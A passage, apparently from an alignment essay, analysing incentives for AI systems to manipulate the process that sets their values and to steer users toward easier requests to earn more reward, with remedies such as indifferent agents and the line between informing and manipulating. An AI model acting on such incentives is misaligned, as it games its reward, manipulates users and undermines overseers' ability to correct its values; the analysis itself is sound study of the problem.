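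Related incentives appear in less extreme settings. Armstrong (2015) argued in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* that an AI that is still learning its values has a reason to manipulate the learning process, because its future values may conflict with its current ones. He described an "indifferent" agent that avoids the problem. *Beyond Preferences* considers an assistant that is trying to maximize its total reward over time and earns reward for carrying out whatever its user asks. If it succeeds at 95% of easy requests and 60% of hard ones, it earns more by persuading the user to ask for easier things. The suggested remedy, which nobody yet knows how to build at scale, is an assistant that does its best at each request but has no preference between futures in which the user makes different requests.

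The appendix shows that an incentive exists, but doesn't predict what any real system will do. The AI it describes can remake a person perfectly without using any resources, and nothing stops it. A weaker version of the incentive, though, needs only some influence over what people want, which advertisers already have.

A rule that forbids an assistant to change its user's mind would also forbid it to tell the student that the last paper took four weeks, which most people would want it to do. A workable rule has to separate informing someone from manipulating them, and people who agree on everything the assistant said may still disagree about whether it informed or manipulated the user.
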